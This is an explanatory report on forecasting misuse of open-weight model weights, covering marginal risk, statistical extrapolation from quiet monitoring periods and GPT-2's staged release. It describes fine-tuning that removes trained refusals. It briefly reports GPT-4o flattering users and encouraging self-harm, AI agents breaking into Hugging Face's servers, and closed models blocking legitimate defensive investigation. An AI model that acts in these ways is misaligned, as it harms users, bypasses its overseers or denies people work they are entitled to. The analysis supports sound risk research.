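# Predicting the Long-Run Misuse of Released Model Weights: What Early Evidence Can and Cannot Show

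## What is released, and what has to be predicted

An artificial intelligence model that writes text or makes images is, for practical purposes, a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful outputs, and they then determine how it turns what a user types into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and the file that holds them can be several hundred gigabytes, according to aicentral, in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The company that trained the model can keep this file on its own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude, or put it on the internet for anyone to download. A model whose weights can be downloaded this way is called open-weight, whether or not the company also publishes the training data and code. Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples.

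Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine the model, hospitals run it without sending patient data to anyone, and speakers of small languages adapt it. It also makes the model available to people who want to commit fraud, break into computer systems or do worse, for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A developer therefore has to predict years of use from what it can learn before release or soon after: laboratory tests, the behaviour of early users, counts of copies and modified versions, and expert forecasts.

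### What a holder of the weights can do

A person who uses a hosted model sends requests to a machine that the provider controls. The provider can record or block those requests, close the account, and change or withdraw the model. A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a machine they choose and needs nothing more from the developer. They can leave out any filters, train the model further, and keep using a version that the developer now regards as obsolete or unsafe. Some providers also let customers train a hosted model, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that such services tend to cost more and allow only what the provider has chosen to build.

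The base model is the model after its first and largest round of training. It typically continues the text it is given, such as the opening lines of a recipe, and may well follow a question with more questions of the same sort. Post-training is all later training, by the developer or anyone else. The developer's own post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training that uses a smaller set of examples, as when a hospital trains a downloaded model on its own medical notes. The hospital's version is a derivative, a modified copy of the released model. A safeguard is anything that developers or others put in place to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as training it to refuse to write a fake email from a bank, or adding a filter that catches such an email in its output.

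A model's trained refusals are stored in its weights, so further training can undo them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. It argues that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, and that protective training can at best make this laborious. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

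Nobody can recall model weights once they are released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. However, a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one on disk. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

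The developer also cannot see most use of the model. People run open models on their own computers, on general cloud services or through specialised hosting companies, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that by default the developer sees none of this use. Specialised hosts know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. For other use, the developer has indirect signals, and Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of comparable hosted models, inspecting derivatives on public sites and sharing incident reports. These can reveal kinds of misuse, but the developer cannot calculate a misuse rate (the number of cases per unit of use) from them, because it sees neither all the cases nor the total amount of use.

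### Two meanings of staged release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes several arrangements between a closed model and a fully public one, ordered by how much access they give. Staged release means giving access in steps and studying each step before taking the next. People use the term for two different procedures. A developer may publish a small, weak version of a model first and larger versions later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. Or it may give the full model to selected users before everyone else, as Z.AI did in 2026 when it gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for evaluation before releasing the weights.

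Staging by size gives the whole public, including misusers, access to each version, but the resulting evidence is about a weaker model than the next one, and no step can be reversed. Staging by user provides evidence about the model intended for release, but the testers are unrepresentative because the developer chooses people it trusts. The developer can still decide against a full release, as long as the weights don't leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days later.

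### The quantity in question

Suppose that a developer wants to know how much successful misuse to expect over the years in which people will hold copies of its model. Divide the future into periods, say years, and number them t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected total M is then

M = Σₜ Nₜ × p(Cₜ, Dₜ)

Here Nₜ is the number of actors who are both willing and able to attempt the misuse in period t, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, which depends on what people can make the weights do by then (Cₜ) and on the defences in place (Dₜ). The formula assumes one attempt per actor per period; if actors try repeatedly, Nₜ has to count attempts rather than actors. It also treats all successes as equally harmful. An equation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) allows the harm to vary. For each route of attack, it multiplies the volume of attacks by the chance of success and the harm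 per success, then weights the result by how far a given form of release exposes society to that route. This equation has no index for time, and over several years the change in each factor may matter more than its starting value.

All of the terms can change while the weights stay exactly as they were on the day of release.

The number of actors can grow because ability spreads. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to those of the model's developer. At the frontier, the largest models are expensive to run and fine-tune, which confines much of the danger to actors with money and expertise. But once a professional team has removed the safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download and run it without any of the team's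 skill. A single upload can therefore raise Nₜ sharply, months or years after release. Cheaper computing also raises Nₜ, but more slowly.

A model's capability can grow after release because its performance depends on more than the weights file. Casper and colleagues cite findings that models significantly exceeded their advertised abilities when fine-tuned on a few examples or made to reason in repeated steps. They also describe an experiment with a model whose developers had kept material on biological threats out of its training data. The model could still answer questions on the subject when given a text containing the answer. Better search tools or software around the model may therefore raise Cₜ without any change to the weights.

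Email filters, software repairs and the screening of DNA orders lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. These defences can improve or fall behind after a release, so they can move the total either way. For this reason, Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model's risk is acceptable may depend on the society that receives it. Open models can also help defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate after safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work as a suspected attack.

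An invented example shows how much this matters. In the first year, 200 people are willing and able to misuse the model, and each makes one attempt with a 1 in 100 chance of success, which gives 2 expected successes. In the second year, a derivative without safeguards raises the number of people to 2,000 and better tools double the chance of success, so the expected number rises to 40. In the third year, improved defences cut the chance to 1 in 400, and the expected number falls to 5. The total is 47. If instead the derivative never appears and the better defences arrive in the second year, the second and third years add half an expected success each, and the total is 3. Because the first year is identical in both cases, a developer whose monitoring window (the period in which it watches early use before drawing a conclusion) closes after twelve months would have the same record either way.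 Even a year with no cases would only put an upper bound on the rate for that year.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

The total M is seldom the right number for deciding whether to release a model, because some of that misuse would happen anyway. A fraudster without the new model can use an older one or write the emails by hand. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask for the marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. In the formula, this is M with the release minus M without it.

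Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six cannot establish an added risk on their own, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that being incomplete does not make them wrong.

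The steps lead to different verdicts for different threats. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, non-experts could run the result on a laptop or a phone, and there were already victims. The judgement about software flaws was a forecast conditional on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption needs to be checked again before the forecast is applied to the models of 2026.

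The comparison shifts over time, because the world without the release changes too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for different groups of actors. It assumes that a group denied the model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, whether by theft, by building its own or by using a competitor's release. If the model is worth q to that group, the expected capability that release adds at time t is q × e^(−λt). At the paper's benchmark rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, release adds about 6 per cent of q after three years. For scattered defenders, at a rate of 0.70, it adds about 12 per cent. For opportunists, who hardly look for substitutes in this model, it adds nearly all of q. These rates are assumptions, and the one for opportunists looks fragile, since they could also use a comparable model that a rival publishes for free. The paper finds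 that withholding a model can delay defenders more than the best-equipped attackers. It does not conclude that release is the better policy, since the answer depends on which group does the harm.

A moving baseline can also hide a rise in total risk. If each of ten successive releases adds 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk at the end is 63 per cent higher than at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to the frog in slowly heating water, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging a new open release by the developer's previous one. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one, a world in which attackers make no significant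 use of AI. But that comparison measures how much risk AI adds altogether, and shows a developer little about the effect of its own decision.

There is no agreed choice between them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own. Counting the systems that competitors are expected to release would be worse still, because each company could then excuse its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless. OpenAI has already used other available models as a baseline, releasing gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than they were. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that such a standard shifts as new models are released.

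### Whether early evidence is enough

Some hold that early evidence is good enough for most releases, because most models lie well behind the best ones available, and a model that can do only what others already do cheaply adds little risk. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend simpler evaluation for models far below the frontier. Better tools in year five will improve older models too, so much of the uncertainty about later years cancels out when a release is compared with its substitutes. Caution also has drawbacks, some of them for defenders. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made that case in a July 2026 letter against prohibiting open weights, CBS News reports. In 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, had advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor developments and stay able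 to respond.

Others hold that early evidence leaves the decisive terms unknown. Tests and first-year monitoring bear on the first few terms of the sum, but the number of capable actors and the abilities people can draw from the weights may rise most in later terms. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety, since people may discover only after release that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. NTIA says its report offers relatively little insight into future releases, and acknowledges that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might come too late for the models concerned. Kapoor and colleagues add that their framework covers only known threats.

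The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it if it is misused. After an open release, a response can still strengthen defences or hold back the next model, but it cannot remove the copies already in circulation. Watching for misuse and then responding may be enough when misuse grows slowly and each case causes limited damage. It offers little protection against a sudden jump in capability, or against a harm so large that even one case would be unacceptable.

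The two camps disagree less about ordinary models than the public argument suggests. Özcan and colleagues would not treat every release alike, and would tie openness to demonstrated safety in tiers. Anthropic's chief executive, whose company did not sign the July letter, also rejects a ban and asks for mandatory safety testing, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*. The camps still disagree about the few releases that match or exceed everything already in circulation. Those releases have no older substitute to compare against, so the uncertainty about later years does not cancel out.

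## What a quiet early period proves: the statistics of extrapolation

After some months of monitoring, a developer may report finding no strong evidence of misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. This rules out high misuse rates among the people and tools the developer observed, and a short calculation gives the highest rate still consistent with the record. Applying that limit to later years requires further assumptions, most of which fail once anyone can copy and modify the weights.

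### The rule of three

Suppose that a developer examines n user-months, and that each has the same chance p of containing a case of misuse, whatever happens in the others. The chance that one user-month contains no case is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians conventionally discard any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

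(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, a familiar tool in clinical trials. If none of 1,500 patients reacts badly to a drug, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as 1 in 500.

Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 user-months and detects no misuse. If it catches every case, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the misuse rate at 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If it catches only one case in ten, that limit applies only to detected cases, and the true rate could be 0.3 per cent. Over another million user-months, the lower rate would produce 300 cases and the higher rate 3,000. If the higher rate rose fivefold after the monitoring period, perhaps because someone published a derivative without safeguards, the same clean record would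 be compatible with 15,000 cases.

In general,

permitted later cases ≈ 3 × t × k / d

where t is the amount of later use divided by the amount observed (100 in the example), k is the factor by which the misuse rate changes, and d is the share of cases that the developer detects. The clean record supplies the 3 and the amount of observed use. The developer has to get everything else from another source.

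These figures are upper bounds, and the true number of later cases may be zero. But a clean early record is also quite likely even when many cases will follow. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000 user-months and the developer detects every case, the first 10,000 user-months have a 61 per cent chance of passing without one. We would still expect about 50 cases in the next million user-months.

Whether a bound of 300 cases is reassuring depends on the harm. Three hundred clumsy scam emails would add little to the number people already send, while 300 attacks on water supplies would be a catastrophe. To lower the bound to one case in the next million user-months, the developer would first have to observe three million without a case, three times as much use as it wants to predict. Monitoring alone therefore cannot establish that a rare disaster won't happen over a period longer than the one monitored.

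A forecast also requires knowledge from outside the record, which can dominate the answer. Two developers might have the same 10,000 clean user-months and perfect detection. One began by treating every misuse rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. By the standard rules of probability, this developer should now put the chance of at least one case in the next million user-months at 99 per cent. The other began by giving even odds that the misuse was impossible with this model, and spread the remaining half evenly over all rates. For this developer, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Neither starting point is very sensible, but the data are not enough to choose between them. A developer needs some independent reason, such as a laboratory test, to believe that the model can't do the harmful task at all. With open weights, that belief has to hold for every version people may later make from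 them.

### The assumptions that open weights break

The calculation requires independent observations. To apply the result to later periods, a developer also has to know its detection rate and assume that later users and tools will resemble those in the monitoring window.

User-months are probably not independent, even for a hosted model. The 10,000 user-months might come from 1,000 people who each used the model for ten months. Someone's willingness to commit fraud probably changes little from month to month, so ten clean months from an honest person provide little more evidence than one. If the developer counts people instead, n is 1,000 and up to 0.3 per cent of users could be misusers. Open weights make the problem worse, because a single skilled team can supply a dangerous derivative to thousands of others, whose misuse then begins at around the same time, after a period with no apparent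 misuse.

The users also change. People who download a model in its first weeks probably include many researchers and enthusiasts, while a criminal who wants a ready-made tool may wait until somebody has built one. Vetted partners in a trial are even less representative of the eventual users. The developer chose those partners because it trusted them, so it would expect no misuse from them even if the model were dangerous.

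The provider of a hosted model controls which version people use and which filters surround it. It can watch for changes in the misuse rate and start a new monitoring window after each update. Holders of open weights can modify the model at any time, and the developer's months without observed misuse then describe a system that misusers no longer use.

Detection is the weakest point. A hosted provider can estimate d by sending simulated misuse through its service and counting how much its staff and filters catch. The developer of an open-weight model can see little of what happens to copies and cannot run this check on machines that other people own. If d is 1 per cent, the permitted rate in the example rises from 0.03 to 3 per cent, and the permitted number of later cases rises to 30,000. If the developer cannot give any lower limit for d, the record puts no useful limit on the misuse rate.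 The developer doesn't know n either, since a download might lead to no use or to a service with a million users.

Some changes after the window could lower the rate, so the factor k can be smaller than 1. For example, email filters improve, and people who enjoy testing the limits of a new model may do most of their testing in the first weeks. A developer that offers a hosted trial before publishing the weights can measure n and estimate d during the trial, which makes its starting rate much more trustworthy. It still has to get k from another source, and k must now account for the loss of filters, account bans and trained refusals.

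### Kinds of misuse that nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to a kind of misuse the developer has thought to look for, and there may be other kinds. Ecologists face a similar problem when they have trapped some of the species in a forest and want to know how many they have missed.

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the best-known case. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Fisher gave an answer that Good and Toulmin improved on in 1956. Their estimate is the number of species seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on, which gives 75 for Corbet's table.

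The general formula is

U = Σᵢ (−1)^(i+1) × tⁱ × Fᵢ = tF₁ − t²F₂ + t³F₃ − …

Here U is the estimated number of new kinds, Fᵢ is the number of kinds seen exactly i times, and t is the number of future observations divided by the number of past ones. Corbet proposed to follow his first two years with two more, so t was 1.

The alternating signs come from the series expansion of an exponential. Suppose a kind appears λ times on average in the first period, with its appearances scattered at random. The chance of missing it in the first period is e^(−λ), and the chance of seeing it at least once in a second period t times as long is 1 − e^(−tλ). The product is the chance that this kind is new in the second period. Expanding 1 − e^(−tλ) as tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − … and multiplying each term by e^(−λ) gives t times the chance of seeing the kind exactly once in the first period, minus t² times the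 chance of seeing it exactly twice, plus t³ times the chance of seeing it exactly three times, and so on. Summed over all kinds, these chances are the expected values of F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, which the analyst replaces with the observed counts.

In an invented example, a developer has recorded 22 cases of misuse that fall into 14 kinds. It has seen 8 of the kinds once, 4 twice and 2 three times. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly 8 in 22, or 36 per cent. For another period with as many cases as the first, the formula gives 8 − 4 + 2 = 6 new kinds. For a future period with five times as many cases, it gives 40 − 100 + 250 = 190.

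That last figure is impossible, because five times 22 cases is 110 cases, which cannot contain 190 new kinds. The estimate is also extremely sensitive to small chance differences in the record. The table shows how it would change if the developer had missed one or both of the kinds that it saw three times.

| Future cases as a multiple of past cases (t) | New kinds if F₃ = 2 | New kinds if F₃ = 1 | New kinds if F₃ = 0 |
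|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 190 | 65 | −60 |

The three columns roughly agree up to t = 1. Beyond that, the powers of t multiply every chance fluctuation in the counts, and by t = 5 a difference of two kinds in the counts moves the estimate from 190 to below zero. Orlitsky and colleagues attribute the failure to this variance. The formula would still be right on average over many records, but a developer has only one.

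*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that, when the future sample is no larger than the past one, the formula's worst-case error is at most twice the lowest any method can achieve. For longer futures, statisticians can stabilize the formula by giving less weight to its later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues do this by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. They prove that these estimators remain reliable for t up to a multiple of the logarithm of the sample size, and that no estimator can do fundamentally better.

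The basic guarantee is that the average squared error, relative to the number of future cases, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/t), where n is now the number of past cases. Leaving constant factors aside, an analyst who wants a typical error of a tenth of the future cases can look ahead to t = 2 with 10,000 past cases and to t = 3 with a million. Each further multiple requires a hundred times as many past cases, because t grows only with the logarithm of n. With 22 cases, the analyst cannot reach even t = 1 at the same standard.

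Misuse also fits the butterfly model badly in some ways. Corbet could rely on an existing classification of species, but an analyst of misuse has to decide what counts as a kind. If the analyst splits the two kinds with three cases each into six kinds, F₁ rises to 14, F₃ falls to zero, and the estimate at t = 1 rises from 6 to 10, although the cases are the same. The method also has to extrapolate to undetected cases before it can extrapolate to future ones. If the developer detects one case in ten at random, its 22 cases stand for about 220, and covering the 198 it missed already requires extrapolating to t = 9. The developer therefore could not reliably estimate how many kinds of misuse had occurred even during its own monitoring window.

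The proofs also require each kind of misuse to keep the same frequency in both periods. If a new tool built in the third year makes a kind of misuse possible for the first time, its frequency in the first year was zero, so that year's counts cannot reflect it. The number of unseen kinds also does not show how severe they are, and a single one could matter more than all the rest.

### Forecasting from near misses

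The methods so far treat each observation as a yes or a no. A model's developer can often learn more by sending the same request many times, because a language model's outputs are partly random. Over 1,000 attempts, one harmful request may get only refusals, while another gets 999 refusals and one useful answer. A test that samples one output per request would probably record both as safe.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, build a forecasting method on this difference. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. They then estimate the highest elicitation probability likely to occur among many more queries than they have tested. These extreme queries often account for most of the danger, although small risks also add up. If 100,000 queries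 each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output would be 63 per cent.

The forecast takes several steps. For each query in a small test set, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Then they extend the line. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, the fitted relation is

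ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

where a and b come from the test set. The straight line rests on a result in the statistics of extremes, according to which the upper tails of many different distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, and check whether it fits.

To illustrate such a line with invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability p of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. On the fitted relation, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries, here by a third. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer could forecast this increase without having received any harmful answers in the test.

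To test the method on misuse, the researchers chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each, all meant to extract instructions. They drew test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, forecast the value for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual value for four models. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating any text.

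In a hundredfold extrapolation, from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings for the worst query, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. That is a large error, though mostly between tiny probabilities. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method. Before a release, underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it.

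In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The keyword is still only a stand-in for usable instructions, which may not lead to a successful attack.

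The longest extrapolations reached about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to the billions of queries that a popular model receives, but they could not check this because generating that many queries would cost too much. The rule of three and the butterfly formula cannot extrapolate nearly as far as three orders of magnitude. This method can because it measures how close each query came to producing harm and assumes a shape for the tail. If the ten highest scores do not yet belong to the tail, as may happen with a small test set, the line will have the wrong slope.

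The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied growth in the number of queries and left changes in their content to later work. Their simulated misusers did not adapt to the model's answers, though real ones may. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small trial can bring the test queries closer to real ones but cannot correct for changes over time. For a hosted model, they propose recalculating the forecast as new queries come in, which would help with such changes. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this because it does not receive the queries.

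Open weights also let people fine-tune the model, and an elicitation probability measured on the original doesn't carry over to the fine-tuned version. A query that the original answers once in a million attempts may get an answer every time from a version with refusals removed. The developer could make such a version itself and run the forecast on it, but the result would cover only the modifications the developer had thought of and carried out. It would still leave out how many people will try the misuse and what defences they will meet.

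### The value of waiting

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology fairly easily while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so entrenched in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

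People lose control of most technologies gradually, and there may be a middle period in which they know enough to act and can still do so easily. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control in a single day, and nearly all the evidence about actual use comes after that. Hosted access restores the middle period because the provider can observe how people use the model and still withdraw it.

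Because nobody can undo a release, waiting can be better than releasing now even when releasing now is worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous in a way nobody can yet recognise, in which case it would also do 500 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 75. Waiting a year gives up 10 units of benefit. But if the developer is certain to learn during that year whether the model is dangerous, it will release the model only in the other 95 per cent of cases, and the expected value rises to 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the developer could recall the weights, it would have much less reason to wait, because it could publish at once and withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble.

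This result depends heavily on how likely the developer is to detect a dangerous model during the year. If the chance is only one in five, the developer will usually release the dangerous model anyway, a year late, and the expected value of waiting falls to 69.1, which is worse than releasing immediately. With these numbers, the chance of detection has to be about half before waiting is the better choice.

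Someone who believes that a trial with selected users misses most later misuse has a weak case for delaying a model's release just to run one. That belief better supports withholding the model altogether, or waiting until defences have improved, since better defences reduce the harm even if no one learns more about the model. Someone who trusts early evidence has a good reason to collect it before release, while it can still change the decision.

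Delay also has drawbacks beyond a year of lost benefits. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that American companies release open models so irregularly that developers, unable to plan around them, build on Chinese models instead. It proposes that American laboratories publish capable models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation, in exchange for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Such a schedule would keep time for testing and make the delay predictable. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects to government restriction more broadly and considers its effects on innovation and liberty a greater danger than open models themselves. Both institutes advocate open competition, and their arguments against delay do not show that any particular model is safe. These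 arguments are stronger where a comparable model is already available, because waiting then prevents little harm.

### Monitoring first

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* gave the US government's most detailed answer to this problem. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. One of its reasons was that a ban would cut off evidence, since researchers and regulators learn about open models by using them. In the example above, a year of waiting reveals less if nobody outside the company can examine the model.

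NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds fixed in advance, and act when a model crosses them. For each risk, officials would keep a list of indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. An appendix gives illustrative thresholds for the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon. One indicator is how much training a person would still need, from a doctorate down to that of an average adult. Another is how hard the materials are to buy. If a person with a master's degree could make the weapon from supplies that carry no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. Under this procedure, the government could act before an attack occurs.

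NTIA also looked for evidence that arrives before an open release. It observed that closed models usually reach a capability before open models do, and it called the time between them the "policymaking runway". If tests of a closed model reveal a dangerous ability, the government can use that time to strengthen defences or restrict the coming open models. This partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma, because people learn about the effects of one model while they can still decide about another.

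The lead time can be short. Experts believe open models are only months behind the most advanced closed ones, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). It may be longer for some abilities than for others. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that Kimi K3, a recent open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trails leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests. A hosted model may give no warning at all of misuse that depends on modifying the weights. NTIA notes that people make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, using open models well below the size threshold in its definition of a powerful model.

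Monitoring also burdens companies, especially small ones, and forced disclosure could expose their trade secrets. NTIA conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, so the policy depended on building that capacity first. Restrictions could drive investment abroad and slow safety research, and they would achieve little if other countries kept releasing comparable models. The fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued with the report limited the advice against restrictions to systems available at the time, so the advice does not cover the models of 2026.

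US policy has moved towards testing before release, but mainly for closed models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, officials told the companies in a private meeting that open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This account rests on unnamed sources, because the government had not published the framework and may never do so. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, adds that the tests are for closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

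One can argue for this arrangement on NTIA's own reasoning, since tests of the best closed models can give warning of the open models that will follow. This works only while open models lag behind closed ones, and only for dangers that appear without modifying the weights. A review that begins after an open model's capabilities have jumped would also come too late if the developer has already published the model. The Straits Times reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, opposes any regulatory regime, saying it would strangle innovation and be obsolete within days.

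The government may collect more evidence about how open models are used. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, warned that open models can serve good or "nefarious" purposes after release. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the group arranged for a study of AI risks at its first meeting and set up a committee on reporting and response. A reporting system that covered open models could raise the share of misuse cases that become known, if victims and investigators can tell which model the attacker used.

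## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, although even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, spam and phishing (fraudulent messages posing as genuine ones), and applications "we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller version.

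Over the next nine months the company published three more versions, ending with the full model. It kept to this plan even after others had released larger models, because it wanted to give the field what it called in November "a test case of a full staged release process". In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) set out the evidence behind the decisions and many of their doubts about it. Most of them worked at OpenAI, so the company was largely assessing its own release.

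### Four versions and four partners

OpenAI had not planned these steps from the start. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review describes the staged release as a change of position in May. OpenAI measured the models' size in parameters, another word for weights.

| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Time in public before the full release |
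|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | nearly nine months |
| May | 355 million | 24% | about six months |
| August | 774 million | 52% | two to three months |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | none |

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). The public had not used it before then, so OpenAI had to decide whether to release it without any record of how the public used it. OpenAI's nine months of monitoring covered only the smallest version throughout.

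OpenAI did have laboratory evidence about the full model. From May it shared the two largest versions with selected researchers, so it was staging the release by user as well as by size. Four organisations became partners. Cornell University studied whether people believe text written by GPT-2. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined how extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods detect the outputs of fine-tuned versions. Partners who received the model under OpenAI's agreement could use it only for approved, non-commercial research. They had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds.

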